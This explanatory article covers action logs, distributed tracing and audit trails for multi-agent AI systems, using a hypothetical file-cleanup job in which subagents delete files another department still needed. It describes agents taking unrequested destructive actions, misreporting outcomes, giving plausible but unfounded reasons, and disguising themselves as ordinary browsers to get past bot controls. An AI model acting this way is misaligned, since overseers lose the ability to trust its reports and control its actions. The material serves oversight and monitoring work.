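# Action logs, tracing and audit trails for multi-agent AI systems

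## What logs, traces and audit trails of AI agents are

Logs, traces and audit trails are records of what a software system did. Engineers have relied on them for decades to find faults and establish who changed what. They matter more for AI agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs, and nobody can tell from the program code which steps it took. When several agents share a job, the record also has to show which agent acted, on whose authority and with what result.

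An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, query a service or change something. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs each request and returns the result as new text. The model then writes its next request. For bigger jobs, companies often use an orchestrator, which is an agent that divides the task among other agents, called subagents.

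Suppose a company spends too much on file storage, and an employee asks an orchestrator to reduce the bill. The orchestrator tells subagent A to list old files and subagent B to delete the files on the list. A searches for files that nobody has changed for a year and returns them all. B deletes most of them, but an outside firm stores the rest, so B asks that firm's agent, C, to delete those. Every tool call succeeds, and the orchestrator reports a saving. Two days later, a report in another department fails because it still needed some of the deleted files.

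The broken report is a side effect, a change that an agent causes outside its task. The other department sees only an error about a missing file. Someone has to find out whether B or C deleted the file, who allowed the deletion, and whether the mistake was in A's list, B's work or the orchestrator's instructions.

### Log, transcript, trace and audit trail

A log is a time-ordered list of recorded events. B's log would have a line for each deletion, with at least the time, the file and the outcome, but not B's reason for deleting the file. A reader would look for the reason in B's transcript, which is the full text of B's run, made up of its instructions, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning if the harness keeps it. The transcript would also include A's list as B received it, so a reader could check whether B deleted exactly the files on the list. A's search would be in A's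 own transcript, because A ran separately.

A trace is the set of records from one task, linked so that each step points to the step that started it. Engineers call each timed step a span. In the storage job, the employee's request is the top span, the handoffs to A and B sit below it, and each deletion sits below the handoff to B. An investigator who starts from one missing file can follow the links from its deletion to B, then to the orchestrator, and from there to A's search. They can follow the links to C only if the storage firm's systems carry the same identifiers and the firm shares its records.

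An audit trail may hold the same events, but its purpose is to let someone outside the team that ran the agents check what happened and who did it without taking that team's word for it. For the storage job, it would contain the employee's request, the permission B used, any approval a person gave, and the storage service's own confirmation of each deletion.

Real systems rarely separate logs, traces and audit trails this clearly. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an orchestrator working with four specialist agents. Each of the five records its model calls and tool calls as traces, but writes them to its own log. No single trace covers a whole task yet, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. According to *Soei* (2026), the session logs of coding agents differ by vendor, omit things, change format without notice and may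 contain secrets. These logs are useful as transcripts, but such flaws make them poor audit trails.

### Who uses the records, and where their needs pull apart

Developers use records for debugging. In the five-agent system just described, a developer who sees a wrong answer can follow the traces back to its source, which may be the orchestrator's choice of agent, a tool call or a model call. The traces also show which agent was slow. Developers want these records to be as detailed as possible, but they usually don't need to keep them for long, and they mostly need them for runs that went wrong.

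Every call in the storage job returned success, so a developer who kept full detail only for runs with errors would have discarded the one record needed two days later.

Operators, the people responsible for agents in daily use, need information while there is still time to act. A full transcript is nearly useless for that, so they want an alert before an agent starts deleting data. Investigators arrive afterwards, sometimes long afterwards, and want details that nobody thought important at the time. They also lack an agreed format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which drew on the views of 23 experts, found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, although Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act already imposes reporting duties.

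Outsiders are in a worse position than any of these. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split between two parties. The affected service sees the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic. The company that hosts the model has logs that tie every model call to a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither can match the two halves alone, a problem that arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An outsider often needs only a link from the event to a responsible party, and the operator has good reasons not to give its transcripts to a stranger.

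Auditors check whether a company followed its rules, so they care about records that the company could not secretly change. Regulators may want such records too, but many of their questions are about totals, such as how many agents operate in finance, and they can answer those from counts without reading transcripts.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that one set of records could serve everyone. The harness logs every model call, tool call and memory access, and the same records support debugging, compliance audits and analysis after an incident. This seems right in principle, but the people who build the logging tend to build it for their own needs. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current tools still mainly serve monitoring, and that their metrics, logs and traces are often unreliable, incomplete or too lacking in semantic information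 to explain a failure.

### The proposal to make agents visible

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to consider all these users together. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. The paper warns that agents remove humans from the process. An agent can take several consequential steps before anyone notices, its effects may surface late, and it may start subagents that add further points of failure. The paper argues that employers supervise staff and shareholders commission audits for similar reasons, and that people who delegate to agents need something comparable. It assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

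An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. It could be a header on a request to a service or a watermark on an image, though a determined user may be able to remove the watermark. The designer has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that some agent took part. Chan and colleagues propose a more detailed "agent card" that might list the agent's goal, tools, permissions, past incidents and user. If B's request carried this card, the storage firm would know whom to contact, but it would also learn a good deal about a customer's business.

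Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It does not require storing the activity, just as a chat service can filter messages without keeping them, so some business customers who refuse logging will accept it. A monitor can only catch problems that are recognisable at the time, so it suits clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools or on spending. A rule that paused every mass deletion until a person approved it would have stopped B, but a rule against unauthorised actions would not, because B had authority to delete. No monitor watching B alone could have detected the other department's report. The paper also recommends that monitors combine signals from many agents, because activity that is harmless from one agent may overload a server when thousands do the same.

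Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. They are the most revealing but also the most intrusive, and their detail can range from brief summaries to a complete record for high-risk work. Chan and colleagues expect both deployers, the companies that run agents for their users, and tool providers to keep logs. A deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while a tool provider's log is better for seeing how the tool's use affected the world. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, Chan says the main reason to keep logs is that people may recognise harmful behaviour only long after it occurred. In the storage job, the delay was only two days. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data raises problems of privacy and power, and they do not call for immediate adoption.

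How well identifiers, monitoring and logging work depends heavily on where the agent runs. A large provider that runs the whole agent on its own servers already handles the inputs and outputs, so it can do all three without anyone else's cooperation. Commonly, though, a company runs the harness itself and calls a hosted model. The provider then sees the text going into and out of the model, but can't directly see the tools or anything the company's software changed on the way.

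If the user downloads a model and runs everything, there is no separate deployer to monitor the agents, so Chan and colleagues look to two other parties. Firms that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of monitoring, though they would miss small deployments and any on the user's own hardware. Providers of tools and services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier, as a bank might do for payments. Chan and colleagues concede that an agent could avoid this check by using the bank's website as a human customer would, but they hope that dedicated interfaces for agents will be convenient enough that most users prefer them. If the storage company ran A and B on its own machines, the storage service's list of deletions might be the only record outside the company's control.

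A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), argues for giving each running agent an identifier, which could optionally be tied to a person or company accountable for the agent. An access token works for only one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity across several services or link a subagent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses are also inadequate, because they change and many users may share one.

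### What developers and companies have adopted

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a draft standard for agent identifiers, written for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. Signing is optional, but an agent's provider that does it keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each signed request carries a signature and that address, so the receiving site can fetch the public key and check the signature. A valid signature proves that a holder of the key signed the covered parts of the request. According to the draft, it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

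A signature can conform to the draft while covering little more than the name of the receiving site. Anyone who captures such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires (the recommended limit is 24 hours). The storage firm's audit trail might therefore contain good evidence that a key belonging to the company had signed something, but weak evidence of which files B asked C to delete. Signers can also cover the web path and the body of the message, but the draft does not require it. Xu and Li (2026) also note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature does not show that an AI model took part.

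Few agents had adopted even the weaker forms of identification by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents through public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had stable, published identifying strings and internet addresses, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

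For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven browsing agents to their own website and turned on the free controls against AI bots from Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Six agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. The researchers could still tell all seven agents apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. This is a useful fallback, but they had trained their classifier on the same seven agents, and a software update could change these patterns.

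*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to document their own work automatically, which is hard to ask of a human employee, but it finds that visibility remains limited. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers counted what developers document and did not test the products, so a company that publishes nothing about its logging may still log everything on its own servers. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), had already found ample information on what agents could do and little on safety and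 risk management.

Surveys of the companies that use agents give a view from the other side.

| Survey finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Can reliably trace agent actions to a human or system in all environments | 28% |
| Can do so only in some environments | 46% |
| Cannot do so at all | 9% |
| Have end-to-end tracing of sessions | 45% |
| Have audit logging that records context | 43% |
| Have none of the monitoring controls listed | 19% |

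These figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Judging by the gap between 45% and 28%, some companies that can trace a session from end to end still can't name the person or system behind each action everywhere their agents run. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey by the same association in which more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, commissioned that survey, so its results should be read with some caution. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 39% said that for sensitive agent actions they relied only on logging and monitoring after the action. With only those controls, the storage company would learn about the deletion after the files were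 gone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on February 17, 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions how to make agents log their actions in a tamper-proof, verifiable way and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. The planned project focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where control is easier, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The storage company could therefore apply such guidance to A and B and still have no record of what C did.

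## Deciding what each record contains

The least a harness could save about one of subagent B's deletions is a single line:

`2026-11-03 14:02:07  delete_file  /archive/sales/2024-q3.csv  OK`

A full record of a file deletion states which file was deleted and when, which agent deleted it, on whose instructions, and what that agent knew about the file. A log entry with only the file name and time leaves out the last three.

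| Field | Entry for this deletion | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Did B act before or after some other event, such as an approval? |
| Agent and version | Subagent B, with the versions of its model, instructions and harness | Did a recent update change how B behaves? |
| Parent step | The orchestrator's handoff to B | What started this deletion? |
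| Action and arguments | `delete_file`, the file's path, "permanent" switched on | Which file went, and can anyone restore it? |
| Inputs the agent saw | The orchestrator's instructions, and A's list with each file's date of last change | Did B have any sign that the file was in use? |
| Stated reason | "On the list of files no longer in use" | How did B explain the deletion? |
| Permission relied on | A service account that may delete anything under `/archive`; no human approval | Did B have the right to do this, and who gave it? |
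| Result | The storage service's confirmation and its request number | Did the file really go? |
| Known side effects | None at first; two days later, "sales report failed" | What else did the deletion break? |
| Deviation from instructions | None, because the file was on A's list | Did B do what the orchestrator asked? |

Real logs can lack basic fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automated rule checker. The logs had no times and rarely showed approvals. A rule such as "a person must approve a deletion before it happens" needs both, so the checker flagged risky kinds of action instead. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

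An agent's name in a log doesn't show what the agent was permitted to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a logging method as recording permissions only if the log contains the permission itself, such as the access granted and its limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also calls for a record of the chain of delegation as it stood when the agent used the tool, which matters because an administrator may change an agent's access the next day. If a person approves an action, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit trails, records who approved it, when, and the text of the request they saw. The text matters because an employee who clicks yes to "Delete 4,000 old files?" has approved something different from one who has seen the file names.

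*Agent Flight Recorder* and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* both call for a record of "intent", but the first means the tool call that the model proposed, and the second means the task or instruction behind the call. Checking whether B followed orders requires both. *Agent Flight Recorder* also stores the outcome that the system observed, not the agent's account of it. B might report that it had deleted everything on the list when the storage service had refused some of the requests, and only the service's replies would show this.

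The harness cannot reliably fill in the last two fields when B acts. The side effect appears only later, so someone has to add it afterward, preferably in a new record that refers to the old one. Recording a deviation requires judgment. The orchestrator never told B to involve another company, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the handoff to C broke B's instructions. It helps to record who made the judgment and to keep the exact instructions so that a later reader can compare them with the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly says that the record for anything marked "verified" should identify the checker and how separate it was from the agent.

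### What happened, what influenced it and what supports it

A record with all ten fields still mixes different kinds of fact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what happened in a run from what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it.

Software can directly record what happened in B's case. The harness passed a request to the storage service, and the service confirmed the deletion. Influence is harder to establish. A's list caused the deletion if B would have left the file alone given a different list, and an ordinary log of one run can't show that, however detailed it is. Someone has to run B again with a changed list, or use special software that tracks how information flows through the agent. Support depends on whether the list gave good reason to believe that nobody needed the file. A person or a model has to read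 the list to judge this. In this case the list did not give good reason, because people may read a file every week without changing it.

So A's list very probably influenced the deletion without justifying it. An investigator who sees that B received the list and then deleted the file could easily mistake that influence for a justification. For similar reasons, Wang and colleagues do not treat the order of two steps as evidence that one depended on the other.

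They also grade each link between records by its source. The harness can log some links itself, such as which tool call produced which result. People or models infer other links afterwards, and these judgments may be wrong. Links that the agent itself asserts are the weakest.

B's stated reason belongs in this weakest group because it is text the model produced and doesn't show the computation that led to the deletion. A model may cite a document it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. B called the files "no longer in use", although A's list showed only that nobody had changed them for a year. B may have misread the list, or it may have deleted whatever the orchestrator sent and written a plausible reason along the way. The record alone can't show which happened, but the reason is worth keeping because it suggests a specific mistake that someone can test for with a rerun.

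Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recording each step of an agent that auditors will have to check, and putting the remaining resources into the ability to replay runs and a careful procedure for judging support. Logging every fragment of text separately would take more resources and would establish neither influence nor support.

The survey found three gaps across the 71 works. Few systems combine detailed records with several uses, such as debugging, safety enforcement and audit. No benchmark in the survey's 25-entry catalogue tests the whole chain, from the evidence and tool results an agent received to its final answer, the changes it made and any recovery. Descriptions of existing systems also give little detail on protecting records from later changes.

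These findings are a reasonable guide to the field, but they don't prove that anything is missing from it. The researchers started with 15 works and followed citations, so they may have missed relevant systems. They did the screening and rating themselves, without an independent second rater. The evidence for the first gap is the weakest, because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose. Seventeen of the works are preprints, and many of them cover runtime enforcement and observability, where the survey finds its sharpest gaps.

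### Which fields help to explain a failure

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how missing fields affect an explanation. They ran three agent systems on public test tasks and collected 380 traces, 220 of which ended in failure. For each step, they saved the agent's full input, its output and any tool results. For each run, they also saved metadata, including the task, the agents' configuration and the system's code.

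Three people experienced in debugging such systems marked the agent or component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, they marked that agent's step instead. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then tried to identify the same agent and step. In the results below, the model also had the correct answer to the task or the outcome of the task's tests.

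| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's main result, a 76% improvement in finding the right step, is a relative increase, from 17% to 30% accuracy. Missing inputs lowered accuracy only a few points more than missing metadata did. Even with the full trace, GPT-4o chose the wrong step about 70% of the time. A newer model would probably do better, but it still couldn't use inputs that weren't saved.

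Chen and colleagues also re-examined 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that contains agents' outputs without their inputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause. The logs mainly lacked the exact information each agent had when it made its decision, not reasoning text, which the outputs sometimes included. With outputs alone, someone investigating the storage job could read A's list and see B's deletions, but couldn't tell whether the orchestrator had shortened or relabelled the list before B received it.

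Replay helped less than saving inputs in this test. Letting the model rerun a failed task and correct a suspected mistake raised its accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, while restoring the inputs to a trace that lacked them had added about 11 points. The reruns covered only the next three steps, so this is a weak test of Wang and colleagues' advice to invest in replay. Still, a company that can do only one of the two should probably save inputs.

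The benchmark can't rank all ten fields because it covers only tasks that agents failed, whereas B completed its task but caused harm elsewhere. Permissions and side effects are central in the storage job, though they may add little when a developer wants to know why an agent gave a wrong answer.

### The Agent Audit Trail proposal

One proposed standard keeps inputs out of the record altogether. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an internet draft, sets out a common format because vendors' formats differ too much for audits that span several systems. Each record must have twelve fields:

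- the record's identifier, the time and the session
- the agent's identifier and version
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a trust level, which describes how well someone has verified the agent's identity
- the identifier of the previous record and a hash of its contents
- the phase, meaning whether the record dates from before, during or after the action

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Including the previous record's hash in each record helps reveal later tampering.

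Sharif added the phase in August 2026, after people who had implemented the first version pointed out that a refusal recorded only afterwards doesn't prove that a check stopped anything. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, with another expected afterwards. Deletions warrant both records in any system, because if B's harness crashed just after sending a request, a record due at the end would never be written.

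The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and requires a hash of a tool call's arguments instead of the arguments. An investigator could therefore see that B had called `delete_file`, but not which file it had deleted. If they knew a file was missing, they could hash the arguments B would have used to delete it and compare the result with the recorded hash, but this works only if they reproduce B's arguments exactly. Otherwise they would need the raw data, which the draft lets a company keep in a separate, restricted system.

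Despite its name, the `parent_record_id` field holds the identifier of the previous record in the session, not that of the parent step. The record of B's hundredth deletion would therefore normally point to whatever B did just before it, rather than to the orchestrator's handoff. An optional field names the mechanism that authorised a call, such as an access token, but not what the token allowed B to delete. Side effects and deviations have no fields of their own, though a company could add them to the action's details.

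The draft has no official standing. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI Ltd, submitted it as an individual, and the Internet Engineering Task Force's page for the first version lists no publication stream. Internet drafts last at most six months, and this one expires on February 19, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The draft maps its fields to the AI Act and several security standards, but that mapping is Sharif's own interpretation.

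### Recording how information moves

Saving B's inputs shows what B had in front of it, but not how the information got there or what fell out on the way. The November 2026 design by Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, addresses this by recording each movement of information between an agent's stores. They distinguish four stores:

- the working context, which is the text the model can currently read
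- the session history, which is the run's transcript
- persistent memory, which the agent keeps from one run to the next
- the environment, meaning the files, websites and services it acts on

Information moves between the parts of an agent system in eight ways. The agent observes something in the environment, acts on it, saves something to memory or delegates work to a subagent. The harness loads instructions and memories into the context, summarises the context when it grows too long, merges old memories, or rolls everything back to an earlier state. A log of tool calls records the actions and perhaps the observations, but misses most of the rest.

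Suppose the employee had asked the orchestrator to spare any file that other departments read, and the orchestrator had passed this on to B. A's long list might then fill B's context, and the harness would summarise the context to make room. If the summary left out the exception, B would delete those files, and its tool calls would look normal. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summarising preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. Their design would record which constraints were in the context before summarising and which remained afterwards.

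All eight kinds of record use the same format, which covers the time and type of movement, who acted and with what authority, the information that went in and came out, and the checks that the harness ran. Each piece of information has one label for how trustworthy its source is and another for how sensitive it is. The record also counts how many times the agent has used an approval, because an agent that retries after a crash may act several times on one approval. Records of actions and rollbacks also identify the saved states involved. The harness writes every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

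To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built the recording software and made 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. Their full records could be used to find the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for standard OpenTelemetry-style traces. The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

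The 98.3% shows that the records work as intended, but not how well they would capture faults nobody had planned for, because the researchers injected six kinds of fault that the records already had fields to capture. When the researchers removed fields, accuracy fell to 48.3% without the links between pieces of information, to 65.0% without the details of authority and saved states, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of summaries. These drops amount to 60, 40 and 18 of the 120 faulty runs. Each kind of fault appeared in 20 runs, so the drops probably reflect how many kinds depended on each field. That makes them a poor guide to which fields matter most in practice. Shah and Kathrotia say the design still needs broader testing on live systems.

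### How much content to keep

Sharif estimates that a busy agent writing 10,000 small records a day would need only 10 to 20 megabytes for them. Full content takes far more space, partly because an agent's input at each step usually repeats much of what came before. A harness can avoid storing most of this repeated text by saving each piece once and listing the pieces in the record. Screenshots are harder to shrink. For agents that work through a screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that storing them takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for every thousand movements of information, compared with about half a megabyte for the records alone.

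Secrets are a more serious problem than storage. A complete log may contain the task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for attackers, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Removing sensitive details reduces the risk, but a general rule for removing them can also remove evidence. Before releasing their traces, Chen and colleagues used automatic filters to strip out local file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every trace by hand. That was sensible for a public dataset, but the same filter would ruin B's record because everyone needs the file path.

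Hashing an identifier such as a file path may not hide it, because anyone who can guess the path can hash the guess and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can compute without a secret key. They keep the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open only to certain people, and the record points to it. This seems the best compromise so far, but it works only while the text is kept. Once the company has deleted B's inputs, a hash can't recover them, though it can confirm that somebody else's copy is genuine.

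Different readers can also see different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests showing affected people only the action that involved them, the basis claimed for it, the provider responsible and the remedy. The sales department could then learn what happened to its file without seeing A's list of everyone else's files.

For every deletion in the storage job, the company could keep a readable record of the path, the permission and the service's confirmation, because nobody can undo a permanent deletion. It could put B's inputs and stated reason in the restricted store. A's searches changed nothing, so brief records of them would be enough, as long as B's saved inputs include the list A returned.

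## Linking the records of many agents into one trace

Someone investigating the storage job could have a complete record of every step and still be unable to connect the records. The orchestrator, A, B and C each write separate records, and other jobs run on the same systems at the same time, so matching records by time alone often links the wrong ones. Distributed tracing avoids this by putting a shared identifier into every record of a job as the software writes it.

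Most tracing tools follow a design that Google built for its own services. One web search at Google could involve thousands of machines. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explain that an engineer who saw a slow search might not know which part was at fault. Earlier researchers had tried to infer the connections statistically from the messages between machines. Google's system, Dapper, attaches identifiers to the request itself, which is more exact but works only if every program passes them on. This worked at Google because nearly all its programs used the same few libraries, so engineers could change the libraries instead of each program. Even then, 73 applications needed some manual work. A company that buys agents from several vendors has no such shared libraries, so it depends on a common standard.

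### How the identifiers travel

A trace grows in five steps:

1. When a request arrives, the first component picks a random trace identifier and opens the root span, which has its own identifier and no parent.
2. When it needs another component, it sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request. Engineers call this pair the trace context.
3. The receiver opens a new span, keeps the trace identifier, and records the sender's span as the parent.
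4. If the receiver calls a third component, it sends the same trace identifier but replaces the sender's span identifier with its own.
5. Each component sends its finished spans to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier and follows the parent links to rebuild the tree.

Dapper collects spans separately from the replies, partly because a component may reply before its own helpers have finished. Agents can also reply before their work is finished. C could tell B that it had accepted the request and then keep deleting for an hour, and the trace would still include those deletions.

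W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, lets products from different vendors pass the context to each other. It defines a header for web requests:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The `traceparent` header contains the format version, the trace identifier, the sender's span identifier, and a flag showing whether the sender may have recorded the trace. A second header, `tracestate`, can carry vendor-specific data.

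The harness or a library inside it, rather than the model, has to add the header to each outgoing request, and it can easily miss some. If B wrote a short script to contact C and ran it as a shell command, the harness would handle only the command, and the script's request would probably have no header.

### The storage job as a trace

The table below shows eight spans from the storage job, all with the same trace identifier. It shortens the span identifiers to two digits. The full trace would have thousands of spans, because every deletion and every call to a model has its own span.

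| Span | Parent | Step | Start (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | Orchestrator handles the employee's request | 14:00:00 | 350 s |
| 02 | 01 | A runs | 14:00:05 | 90 s |
| 03 | 02 | A searches for old files | 14:00:12 | 75 s |
| 04 | 01 | B runs | 14:01:40 | 245 s |
| 05 | 04 | B deletes `/archive/sales/2024-q3.csv` | 14:02:07 | 0.2 s |
| 06 | 04 | B asks C to delete the remaining files and waits | 14:04:10 | 90 s |
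| 07 | 06 | C runs | 14:04:11 | 88 s |
| 08 | 07 | C deletes one of those files | 14:04:30 | 0.3 s |

Suppose B's request to C had no `traceparent` header. Under the W3C standard, the receiving software creates a new trace identifier. Span 07 has no parent, and span 08 still points to 07, so the two spans form a separate trace at the storage firm. They are missing from the company's trace, where an investigator can see that B asked an outside service for something and waited 90 seconds, but not that C deleted anything.

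A header missing higher up removes more spans from the trace. If the orchestrator had sent no header to B, spans 04 to 08 would all have been missing. The company would see the orchestrator ask for a list of old files and then report a saving, with no deletions in between.

A span can also lose its parent but keep its trace identifier. If the central store lost span 04, spans 05 and 06 would become orphans, or spans whose parent can't be found. They would still appear with the rest of the job. This is much easier to repair than a missing header, which causes no error in either trace.

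### Standard names for what agents do

The header connects spans but doesn't specify what a span about an agent should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and software for monitoring, is trying to standardize this. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group's conventions, which are standard names for operations and for the fields in each span, first covered calls to language models and later added agents and tools.

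OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes these operations:

| Operation | What the span covers | Spans in the storage job |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | None, if the agents already existed |
| `invoke_agent` | Running an agent, locally or remotely | 01, 02, 04, 06, 07 |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call | 03, 05, 08 |
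| `chat` | A call to a model | Not in the table, though each agent makes many |

An `invoke_agent` span must record the operation name and the model's provider. It should also record the agent's identifier, name and version if they are available. The conventions do not require the name of the person who authorised the run.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, which define one span on the agent's side and one on the tool's side, with the W3C trace context passed between them (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). MCP can run over channels without web headers, so the context has to travel inside the message. The trace still breaks if a tool provider ignores that context.

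The text of instructions and messages is not recorded by default, and OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* puts the content of tool calls and their results in the same category. With default settings, span 05 could therefore lack the file's path, as a record in Sharif's format would. Dapper also left out the content of requests, because some engineers who used the traces had no right to see it. That was reasonable for finding slow servers, but a company whose agents delete things should probably record the content of at least the tool calls that do the deleting.

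The conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection into a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. The main collection now lists the old definitions as deprecated, but only because they have moved. Wang, writing in October for TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, reports that the new repository still gave their status as "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. Field names can therefore still change, and a search for the older `gen_ai.system` may miss spans that use its replacement, `gen_ai.provider.name`. Anyone who keeps traces for long should record which version of the conventions they use.

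Vendors are already adding support ahead of a release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) that developers could export traces from its managed agents and APIs. Smith (2026) describes the feature as a public beta in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. Connecting each new agent framework still takes considerable engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of AI agents does much of this work and engineers review it.

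A product that advertises OpenTelemetry support may still produce traces that don't fit together. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog (Groves, 2026), compares tools that produce OpenTelemetry traces. Some tools replaced the standard field names with their own, and one sent every number as text. OpenLIT, which Groves otherwise rated highly, attached tool calls to the parent span as extra fields. In the storage job, all of B's deletions would share span 04, so an investigator could not link to an individual deletion. Wrong field names are hard to notice because they produce zeros on a chart instead of errors. Groves calls the ranking personal, and some of the products have probably improved since May, but the advice to inspect the raw spans from one's own system still seems right.

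### Where a tree is the wrong shape

Each span has one parent, so a trace forms a tree, but agents often work in ways that a tree cannot represent. In the storage trace, the runs of A and B sit side by side below the orchestrator with no link between them, even though B deleted exactly what A had listed. If the orchestrator had split the search between two copies of A working in parallel, and B had waited for both lists, the tree would not show which list contained the sales file.

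Sigelman and colleagues found a similar problem at Google. Some systems save time by carrying out several requests together. Dapper could assign the combined work to only one trace, so one request looked responsible for all of it. C might also combine deletions for several customers in this way.

OpenTelemetry addresses this with span links, which are references from one span to another in the same trace or a different one. B's run could keep the orchestrator as its parent and link to both searches. A combined deletion could link to every request it served.

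Links also help when agents communicate through shared memory. Suppose A saves its list in a shared folder and B reads it three hours later as part of a separate job. A never sends B a request, so there is no header to carry the trace context. A's harness would have to save the context with the list, and B's harness would have to use it to link B's run to A's trace. Linking is usually better than making B's run part of A's trace, which might then keep growing for as long as anyone used the folder.

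The broken report needs the same kind of link. It runs two days later in its own trace, and the file that could have linked it to B no longer exists. If the storage service kept the trace identifier of the request that deleted each file, the report's error message could include that identifier, and the sales department would know where to start investigating.

#### Clocks that disagree

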